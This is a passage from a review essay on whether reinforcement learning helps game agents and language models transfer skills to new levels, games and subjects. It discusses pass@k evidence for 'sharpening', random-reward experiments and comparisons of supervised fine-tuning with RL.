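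Even Procgen tests transfer only at the first distance. Each agent trained on one game and was tested on new levels of that game, so a good result doesn't show whether the agent could play a different game.

### One network for many games

In 2022 two groups each trained one network on dozens of games and then tested it on games they had left out. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, built Gato, a 1.2-billion-parameter network that played Atari games, controlled simulated robots and a real robot arm, captioned images and held simple conversations. Gato learned by imitation rather than RL, from recordings of specialist agents, most of which had been trained with RL. Text and captioned images made up about 15% of its training mix. Gato scored more than half as well as the specialist on 450 of its 604 control tasks, and it matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari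 games.

To test transfer, the researchers removed four tasks from the training data and trained smaller versions of Gato on different parts of the rest. They then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of a removed task. On a pole-balancing task and a robot assembly task, the version trained on everything did best, followed by the version trained only on the same family of tasks. On a task in a 3D world, training on the same family alone was enough. But on Atari Boxing, a network that started from random parameters seemed to learn better than any of the pretrained ones.

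Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. If so, other Atari games look too different as well, because pretraining on those alone didn't help either. A forum analysis, *Gato's Generalisation*, concludes from these results that fine-tuning is fast after pretraining on closely related tasks, slow without it, and worse than training from scratch after pretraining on unrelated tasks. The claim about closely related tasks has good support. Gato had only ever stacked red blocks on blue ones before it was fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones. It then succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot, against 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on that task. The claim that pretraining on unrelated tasks does harm rests mostly on Boxing.

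In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result using only Atari games. They trained a 200-million-parameter network on recordings of DQN agents learning 41 games, including the agents' early bad play. The network learned to predict both the future score and the next action. During play, it first picked a high but plausible future score, then an action consistent with it. It averaged 126% of human level across the 41 games, although agents trained on a single game still did better.

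Lee and colleagues held out five games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner. They fine-tuned the pretrained network on 1% of the recordings for each, and it beat every alternative they tried. They didn't train the same network from scratch on that 1%. Their from-scratch baseline used another method, called CQL, so the network's lead over it reflects both pretraining on the other 41 games and a better method. In a fairer comparison, CQL pretrained on the 41 games also beat CQL trained from scratch, so practice on some Atari games seems to have helped with others. They ran each training only once, and they left open whether the network could play a new game without fine-tuning.

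The results from Boxing and from these five games suggest different conclusions about transfer, and nobody has established why. The five held-out games are of common types, such as mazes and shooting games, so the training set may have included games more similar to them than to Boxing. The number of training games may also matter. In CoinRun, agents needed thousands of levels to learn one simple game in a general way, which suggests that 41 games are far too few if games resemble levels in this respect. Yao attributes the poor transfer of early agents to their lack of prior knowledge, but the lack of variety in their training could also explain it, and pretraining on text changes both at once.

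### Atari since 2025

Carmack now works on this problem at his company Keen Technologies, where Sutton was also a researcher in 2025. In a talk presented in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that many research questions about Atari remain open, even though the best agents now match or beat top human scores on most of the games after hundreds of millions of frames. His notes focus on learning games one after another. When an agent returns to a game it once played well, after a long time on others, it plays little better than random at first. It relearns the game faster than it first learned it, so it has retained something, but a person returning after years would retain much more.

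Agents do no better at transferring what they learned to new games. Carmack thinks an agent that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games should pick up the next one much more effectively, yet even the best agents start a new game playing "like an idiot". He also recalls an OpenAI contest that let entrants prepare on some levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and then gave them a million steps on new ones. The winners learned the new levels from scratch. These are an experienced programmer's observations, and the notes give no measurements to support them. Carmack proposes a benchmark that would provide some. An agent would cycle through a set of games, and only its scores in the last cycle would count. To do well, it would have to learn quickly, remember, and carry skills from one game to the next. It would also have to beat the best agent that learns each game from scratch, which most earlier claims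 of transfer did not require.

Sutton is more optimistic about the forgetting. Sequoia Capital reports that he considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method from his group. A cure would let an agent keep its old skills, but the agent might still be unable to use them in a new game.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), also at Keen Technologies, built a robot for *Physical Atari* that watches a screen through a camera and works a real joystick. It learned six games for six hours each, and they then ran what it had learned on a second robot of the same design. It did worse in all six. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball because the timing was slightly off. The game, levels and rules were unchanged, so this is a smaller change than even the first of the four distances. In the two games where the researchers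 let the agent keep learning on the second robot, it improved. That fits Sutton and Javed's case against freezing a model's parameters, although an agent with only six hours of practice may be unusually fragile.

Agents without language pretraining can transfer to new levels if their training is varied enough, but their transfer to new games is weak and depends on further training. No agent in these experiments trained on some games and then played a different one well without further training. If RL on a few games made a language model better at an unfamiliar game with no practice on it, that would be a real advance on these results. It would also be harder to interpret, because the language model might have read a guide to the game during pretraining, whereas an Atari agent that starts from random parameters can't have. Carmack, who chose not to work on language models, admits he is a little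 wary that they might overtake his approach. He asks whether a language model could carefully learn to do well in an environment that was never in its training data.

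## Does reinforcement learning add abilities, or make existing ones more reliable?

An Atari agent that starts from random parameters has to learn everything through RL, but a language model has already learned a great deal from text before RL begins. If its score then rises, it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers call the latter effect "sharpening". If sharpening is all RL does, it can improve performance on a new task only by making skills the base model already had more reliable.

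### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Researchers mostly try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the score shows how many problems the model can solve given enough tries, so researchers use it as a stand-in for the limit of the model's abilities. Nobody knows $p$ exactly. In practice they draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include a success, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

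Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99%. After RL, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 is now 45%, nine times as high, but its pass@100 is 50%. With 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model scores higher.

A crossing like this looks like sharpening because the trained model solves no problem that the base model couldn't. RL made one existing solution common and lost another. If RL had only added abilities, the trained model would stay ahead however many attempts each model got. But the average doesn't show which problems changed. A model that learned to solve one new problem and lost the ability to solve two old ones would produce the same crossing.

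### The crossing in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

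They also used GRPO themselves to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems and held back another 821 from the same collection for testing. The scores are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
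| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy rose almost equally on training problems and new ones, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell very little. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. At 128 problems a step, the run had gone through its training set almost 29 times by the end. CoinRun agents trained on too few levels behaved similarly, so the later loss may come more from too much practice on too few problems than from RL in general.

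Yue and colleagues' comparison of six RL algorithms points the same way. Pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0 and 69.7, against 69.1 for the base model, with three of the six algorithms very slightly above the base model. These runs more than doubled pass@1 but barely raised pass@256. It is less certain that RL reduces the range of problems a model can solve, and this seems to depend on how long the model is trained.

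Yue and colleagues also showed that pass@k can detect a new ability when there is one. Distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k well above the base model's at both small and large $k$. They also claimed that every line of reasoning in the RL-trained model was already in the base model, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found that the base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, but they checked only 16 solutions to each of two problems.

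### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess evenly across that range, but a base model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so it has more chances to be right by accident. Some of the base model's lead at large $k$ could therefore be luck.

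Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning or guessing. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they removed questions that a model answering without reasoning got right only occasionally, since those seemed open to guessing. That left 18 questions. Of the six hardest they could judge, the base model had valid reasoning for five and the trained model for four. Both samples are tiny, and the AIME one is too small to settle much.

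Programming is a better answer to the objection, because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by chance, and the curves crossed there too. But in one range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that studies which also check the reasoning have reported more favourable results for RL than studies which check only the answer.

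### Gains that the average hides

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the usual training recipe almost guarantees a fall in pass@256. Suppose one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, which suggests that the chance of success per attempt, $p$, is around 1/8. Pass@256 is then $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can still raise pass@1, but it cannot meaningfully raise pass@256, and it keeps shifting probability towards the solutions the model already produces most often. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over one dataset, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

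They then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, so the average fell. Some problems may only appear to have become solvable, because no finite number of attempts can distinguish a missing ability from a very rare one. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of showing no success in 256, and it may well show one next time without any learning.

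Their other experiment is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so it never trained on a correct solution, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so a group of eight failures contributes nothing to the update. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong attempt a score of −1, which made the model's usual mistakes less likely and left more probability for everything else.

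This is closer to better searching than to new knowledge, and the method built on this idea produced modest gains. At 256 attempts, it matched the base model on one benchmark, beat it by less than half a percentage point on two, and beat it by 10 percentage points on AIME 2025, or three of the 30 problems. These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset.

Cai and colleagues gave models worked solutions to problems they found hard. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed and picked 20, ten that took it just over 32 attempts and ten that lay just past the limit of 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then ran GRPO, and did this for three rounds. Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose 9.8 points above the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher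 supplied few solutions, but training on them was still imitation. The result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, and it is weak evidence that RL by itself lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Models whose whole training is known

Nobody can say for certain what a model trained on the internet knew before RL. The cleanest way to avoid this problem is to create all of the model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this at Carnegie Mellon University with 100-million-parameter models in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the pass@k study.) They used arithmetic word problems generated from graphs that specify which quantity depends on which. An answer counted only if every step matched the graph, which excluded lucky guesses.

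Pretraining covered puzzles of 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on puzzles from one of four difficulty ranges and tested the models on puzzles of up to 20 operations. On puzzles of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the sharpening account predicts. But RL on puzzles of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on puzzles of those lengths. It also raised pass@128 on puzzles of 15 to 20 operations, which were not in the RL training and on which the base model had scored near zero. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Training on puzzles that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

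So RL did enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, including longer ones than it had practised. The longer puzzles used the same operations, though, which suggests that the distinction between adding abilities and making them more reliable depends partly on whether one measures single steps or whole problems. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. If its accuracy per step rises to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time, which looks like a new ability even though the model has only become more reliable at each step.

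Zhang and colleagues use the result to reconcile Yue and colleagues' findings with those of *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used longer training on more varied tasks and makes the best-known claim that RL can expand what a model can do. The negative results come mostly from standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, whereas *ProRL* reported its success on synthetic reasoning tasks at which base models do badly. This explanation is sensible, but the studies also differ in length of training and variety of tasks, and variety may matter a good deal given the results on 2,000 problems.

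A second experiment tested how much exposure to a setting the model needed before RL. The researchers wrote puzzles with the same structure in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining included puzzles of every length in the first setting, but only the simplest puzzles, with two operations, in the second. RL could teach the model to solve longer puzzles in the second setting, up to 20 operations, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or none.

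That threshold applies to learning a setting that is included in RL. The experiment doesn't show transfer to a setting left out of RL, because half of the RL problems came from the second setting. One per cent of ten billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice for a small model. Nobody knows whether the threshold for a large model is a share of the data or an absolute amount.

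The same group tested mid-training, an extra stage of text prediction on data chosen to resemble the RL tasks. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest puzzles. Using most of the compute for RL worked best on those puzzles, while a lot of mid-training followed by a little RL gave the best pass@1 on the intermediate ones.

### A proof that GRPO only reweights

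Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, make the case for sharpening in mathematical form. They consider RL with a right-or-wrong reward and a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the base model. If the base model answers a problem correctly with probability $Q$, the best possible policy under that objective answers correctly with probability

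$$\frac{Qa}{(1-Q)+Qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, $a$ is about 148. The success rate on a problem that the base model solves 5% of the time rises to 89%. A rate of one in 100,000 rises only to about 0.15%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that GRPO cannot discover new solutions, because the ceiling comes from the penalty. *DAPO* dropped the penalty, as did Yue and colleagues in their main runs. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula gives a success rate of 100% on any problem with $Q$ above zero. In practice, it can still be hard to sample even one success.

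The formula also assumes that the model can change its answers to one problem without affecting the rest. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on some problems can change its answers to others. The proof leaves out this transfer, which Prakash and Buvanesh observed when they trained a model only on small graphs and $Q$ rose on the large ones too.

The experiments by Ni and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They trained models of about 45 million parameters from scratch to transform short strings, either by replacing each character according to a fixed table or by rotating the string. Models pretrained on each operation applied twice in a row, but never on one followed by the other, scored 0% on the combination both before and after GRPO. When 2.5% of the pretraining data contained the combination, accuracy was 75% before GRPO, which added at most 10 percentage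 points. Similarly, models pretrained on one and two replacements scored 0% on three, before and after GRPO.

Variety may again explain why Zhang and colleagues' models extended to longer problems and these models did not. A model that has seen problems of nine different lengths is more likely to learn a general procedure than one that has seen two. The amount of RL also differed, with 200,000 problems in one study and 1,000 in the other. One of Ni and colleagues' results goes against the simple version of their conclusion. Models pretrained only on two and three replacements scored 0% on a single replacement, yet GRPO on single replacements raised their score by 6 points. The models had presumably already learned the single step as part of the longer tasks, despite scoring zero on it alone.

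### Rewards from a coin toss

RL can raise a model's score even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

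Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must have had most of this ability already. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, and no more than 35% of the rest. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose above 90%. Shao and colleagues also got much of the same benefit without training by making every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of one of Meta's Llama models from 36.8% to 15.2%.

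Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain why coin-toss rewards favour existing habits. The advantages average zero, so the updates should cancel out. But clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so the cancellation is incomplete and the model does more of what it already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

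Other researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes a study that found that the clipping effect was too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model could also improve with uninformative rewards, but only on two kinds of task and almost never by writing code.

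Contamination, meaning that the model saw test problems during pretraining, may also explain why random rewards raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the Qwen model towards retrieving stored answers. The AIME results fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and all the other kinds changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

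Some of the gain probably comes only from how the model presents its answers. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct, and under that rule Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 64.5% on MATH-500 instead of 49.4%. The two studies also used different prompts and sampling, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the scoring rule. But the 49.4% starting score may underestimate the model's ability, which would exaggerate the improvement from random rewards.

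Correct rewards may still teach the model something. With them, the share of solutions written in code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Random rewards did not produce this pattern. Shao and colleagues also limit their claim about latent abilities to RL at the scale of open-source projects, which is far smaller than the scale at leading laboratories.

A rise in a Qwen model's mathematics score is poor evidence that the reward being tested works. Shao and colleagues warn against relying on one model family, because uninformative rewards that work on Qwen often fail on Llama and on OLMo, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. Chen and colleagues' results on overtraining all come from the same model that improves with rewards assigned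 at random, though pass@256 is harder to raise with such rewards than pass@1. The small models that Zhang and Ni and their colleagues trained from scratch avoid the contamination problem but are very unlike a commercial model.

A study of transfer, say from a game to mathematics, can control for this fairly easily by training a second copy of the model on the same game with random rewards and giving both copies the same mathematics test. If the second copy improves as much as the first, winning the game did not cause the improvement. The prompt may still have contributed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

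## Does training on mathematics, code or one set of rules carry over to others?

Many researchers repeat the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which comes from the paper in which Chu and colleagues introduced the card game GeneralPoints. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model a little supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. During RL, a program checked each answer, gave feedback and let the model try again. They then tested the models under rules that differed from those in training.

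### A new rule for a familiar task

In GeneralPoints, face cards counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions through real city streets. In training it answered with compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to answer with turns such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule. Scores are the percentage of games solved in GeneralPoints and the percentage of correct steps in V-IRL.

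| Test under the changed rule | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered all four, but most of the gap between them comes from SFT's losses. After RL, the model still failed 85% of the text games. Its improvement also depended on retries. Under the new rule, RL added 6 points when the program checked up to ten answers per game, but only about half a point when it checked one. Part of what transferred may therefore be skill at correcting an answer after feedback.

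The gains were larger when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. RL on black cards raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, and RL on routes in New York raised the score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered both scores.

RL still needed some SFT first. Without it, the Llama model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer, and every RL run failed. But after too much SFT on the old rule, RL couldn't restore performance under the new one.

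### Why imitation failed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to play Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested it with prompts that asked for 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead. It solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none with numbered moves. When they still asked for numbers but accepted only the old words, it solved 93%. The model could still play Sokoban, but it did not follow the instruction on how to name the moves, which had never changed during training.

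Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. They varied the prompt, for example by giving the moves random names in each training example, and replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The scores are percentages.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger board | GeneralPoints, face cards 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0 | 64 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89 | 53 | 7 |
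| SFT on worked reasoning | 80 | 53 | 86 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 98 | 74 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 69 | 34 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with numbered moves but barely helped with Chu and colleagues' card rule, probably because the model had still never practised with a card worth more than 10. Worked reasoning helped much more with the card rule.

So SFT doesn't always lead to memorisation. But the worked reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same games. Their RL baseline in Sokoban was also weak, because it rewarded the model for each move that matched an expert's rather than for solving the puzzle. The results show that a model can acquire a transferable skill by imitation once another model has learned it through RL, but not that imitation could have replaced RL from the start.

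Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for the damage. They measure how far training has moved a model from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. Suppose the original model gives each of two correct answers half the time. If every SFT example uses the first answer, training might push the probabilities to 99% and 1%, a divergence of 1.61. RL rewards both answers equally, so their probabilities barely change and the divergence stays near zero. RL also learns only from answers the model already gives, which keeps the trained model close to the original.

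One study trained dozens of 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved performance on the new task but lowered those scores. The KL divergence between the trained and original models accounted for about 71% of the variation in how much the language models forgot. SFT on solutions from an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL did, so the choice of examples mattered more than the training method.

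Staying close to the original model explains how RL preserves old skills, but it doesn't by itself explain how a model gains new ones. In the text version of V-IRL, the model's score fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with SFT, so it lost a skill it already had. With RL, the score rose from 80.8% to 91.8%, and this gain is the evidence of transfer.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at the fourth distance, a new domain. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, either with RL or with SFT on a larger model's solutions, and then tested it on other subjects.

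| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

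RL on mathematics improved every score, and RL also did better than SFT in a survey of more than 20 released models. But some of these scores can't reflect ability alone. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%, yet the base model scored 35.7% and the SFT model 2.3%, probably because they gave answers the scoring program couldn't use. The base model's 10.7% in planning may be low for the same reason. On the other three reasoning tests, RL still raised the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, while SFT raised it only to 37.5%.

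Learning the answer format can account for a large share of such gains. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models to find counterexamples to false theorems. Its base model scored 13% on the mathematics test MATH-500, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the template, and the score rose to 55%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, and this 10-point gain is better evidence of transfer than the earlier one.

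Huan and colleagues may also have stopped SFT too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on mathematics solutions from a similar teacher. They too found little or negative transfer after one pass through the data, but after eight passes the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and the instruction-following score from 64.2% to 68.9%. The model's answers were very long and full of unproductive attempts early in training, then became shorter and more accurate. The training also weakened the model's resistance to harmful requests.

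Even training on worked solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, helped the 14-billion-parameter model in other subjects. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gained less, and InternLM2.5-20B, an older and weaker model, hardly improved on AIME. The model's initial ability seems to matter more than its size.

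RL also typically learns from many attempts at each problem, while SFT usually gets one solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this difference in the amount of data, using Qwen2.5-7B. RL on mathematics raised the model's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT nearly matched that when it had as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, and fully matched it with about 98,000 wrong attempts added. SFT did better than RL when 90% of its data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model.

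Again, the best data came from a model already trained with RL. Format probably affects these averages too. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten choices, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and one SFT model 1.1%, which is far below chance.

These replies undermine the slogan as a claim about training methods, since SFT can transfer just as well with the right examples. The finding that RL on mathematics can improve other skills still stands. RL's practical advantage is that the model generates its own suitable examples.

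### Gains that stop at the next subject

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 released RL-trained models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, RL raised scores by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and lowered them by 3.19 points in other subjects.

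Results varied widely between models. Only ten of the 18 improved in their own training subjects, and six improved outside them. In one family trained on code, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other subjects, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 on both. The median change outside the training subjects was also negative, at about −2.5 points, so a few extreme cases don't explain the overall result.

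Training on either mathematics or code improved results in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code, while those trained only on code gained 9.5 in code and 15.4 in mathematics. Both groups gained more in the subject they weren't trained on, which suggests that some of the gain came from general habits such as answering in the right form. Models trained on either or both subjects lost 0.3 points on knowledge-intensive tests.

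The released models differ in data, algorithms and much else, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then used GRPO to train separate copies of it, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject.

- *Mathematics:* the model improved in mathematics and code but got worse on knowledge-intensive tests. Overall it gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere.
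- *Code:* it improved in code and got significantly worse on knowledge-intensive tests.
- *Knowledge-intensive subjects:* it improved in mathematics, stayed about the same in code, and got worse in its own area.

Hu and colleagues conclude that skills transfer between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. The results for mathematics and code fit that conclusion, but those for the third model don't, since it improved only in a subject it hadn't practised. They also say that changing the base model didn't help, yet a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics gained a small but statistically significant 1.4 points in other subjects.

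Some of their knowledge tests have the same scoring problem as Huan and colleagues'. The medical questions in PubMedQA are usually answered yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score about a third. One released model scored 1.28% after training on finance, compared with 3.26% for its base model. Both scores are far below what guessing would achieve, so the difference reveals little about medical reasoning.

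The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that practice in mathematics helps with programming. Their results differ mainly on other subjects. Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model, while Hu and colleagues trained a much smaller model that had already learned to reason. The base model had more undeveloped ability for RL to bring out and could gain more from learning to answer properly. Nobody has trained both kinds of model at both sizes, so we can't tell whether size or earlier reasoning training explains the different results.

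### Subjects the model already knows

If RL mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, training on one subject should help most with other subjects that are common on the internet. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested this with GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

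Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved little without training on those tasks. Within mathematics and code, training in other domains helped most on the easier tests. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. The researchers attribute the pattern to how much of each domain was in the base model's pretraining data, but they didn't measure that.

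The contrast is clearest in zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of GURU, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4%. Three models of the same size that other groups had trained on mathematics or on science and technical subjects scored 1.0% or less. At 32 billion parameters, the GURU model scored 45.2% and the others at most 1.2%. The GURU models had practised these puzzles, so their scores show generalisation only to new examples, the first distance. The other models' skill at mathematics did not carry over to the puzzles.

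Training in all six domains gave little clear advantage outside them. On two tests outside those domains, the 7-billion-parameter GURU model did no better than the best of the three other models. The 32-billion-parameter version matched the best alternative on one test and was about 5 points ahead on the other.

Later work found a similar division. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test only after training on logic, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off around 30%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that trained models improved on the base model in nine of twelve pairings of training and test subjects, and that mathematics was the most useful subject to train on.

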